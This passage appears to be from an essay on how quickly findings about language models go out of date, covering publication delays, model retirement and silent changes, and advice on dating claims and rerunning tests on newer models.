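Widely cited findings aren't a random sample. Many describe embarrassing failures that developers had good reason to fix, so less famous findings may last longer. An effect that has faded overall may still be strong in some models. A few of the original studies may also have exaggerated their effects. Exaggeration alone would have made the effects look weak in older models too, so the trend across release dates helps separate exaggeration from real change.

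The effects that strengthened are a warning for anyone who uses self-generated metrics. Better models have stopped making many simple mistakes, but that is no reason to expect them to grade their own work more fairly.

Much of a finding's useful life passes before a journal publishes it. In the 25 journal articles that Iacono examined, the newest model tested was typically 395 days old when the article appeared, compared with 56 days in the 14 preprints. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question, although the researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner recommends releasing results as preprints before peer review, and perhaps skipping review for findings that would be out of date by the first round of revisions.

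Skipping review would also remove a chance to catch errors, and speed doesn't make a single run more informative. A better compromise is to publish the result quickly with its logs, label it as a lead, and start the follow-up at once. Parts of that follow-up can be automated. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them or their appendices. This kind of check reuses the original data, so it can't replace new runs.

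Waiting can make follow-up runs impossible, because models are retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Even a model that is still available may have changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes one whose pattern of biases shifted within a year under the same name, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. Its broader finding, that models favor elite education when they assess venture pitches, held in all 16 model runs, across five providers and 13 months.

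Researchers should decide early whether their claim concerns one model or language models in general. For one model, they need to finish the runs while it is available, or choose an open-weight model and keep a copy. They should also date the claim, as Iacono recommends, by writing that a particular version achieved a score on a particular date rather than that "LLMs" achieve it. For a general claim, they can register the test for the next model, or rerun a few of the most informative cases on each successor. Only three of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit had clearly rerun anything on a newer model.

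A negative result on a successor model doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. The behaviour may have been common in the old model and absent from the new one, or the first run may have been a fluke. Once the company has withdrawn the old model, nobody can run it again, so only the original logs and any repeat runs made before the withdrawal can help distinguish the two explanations.
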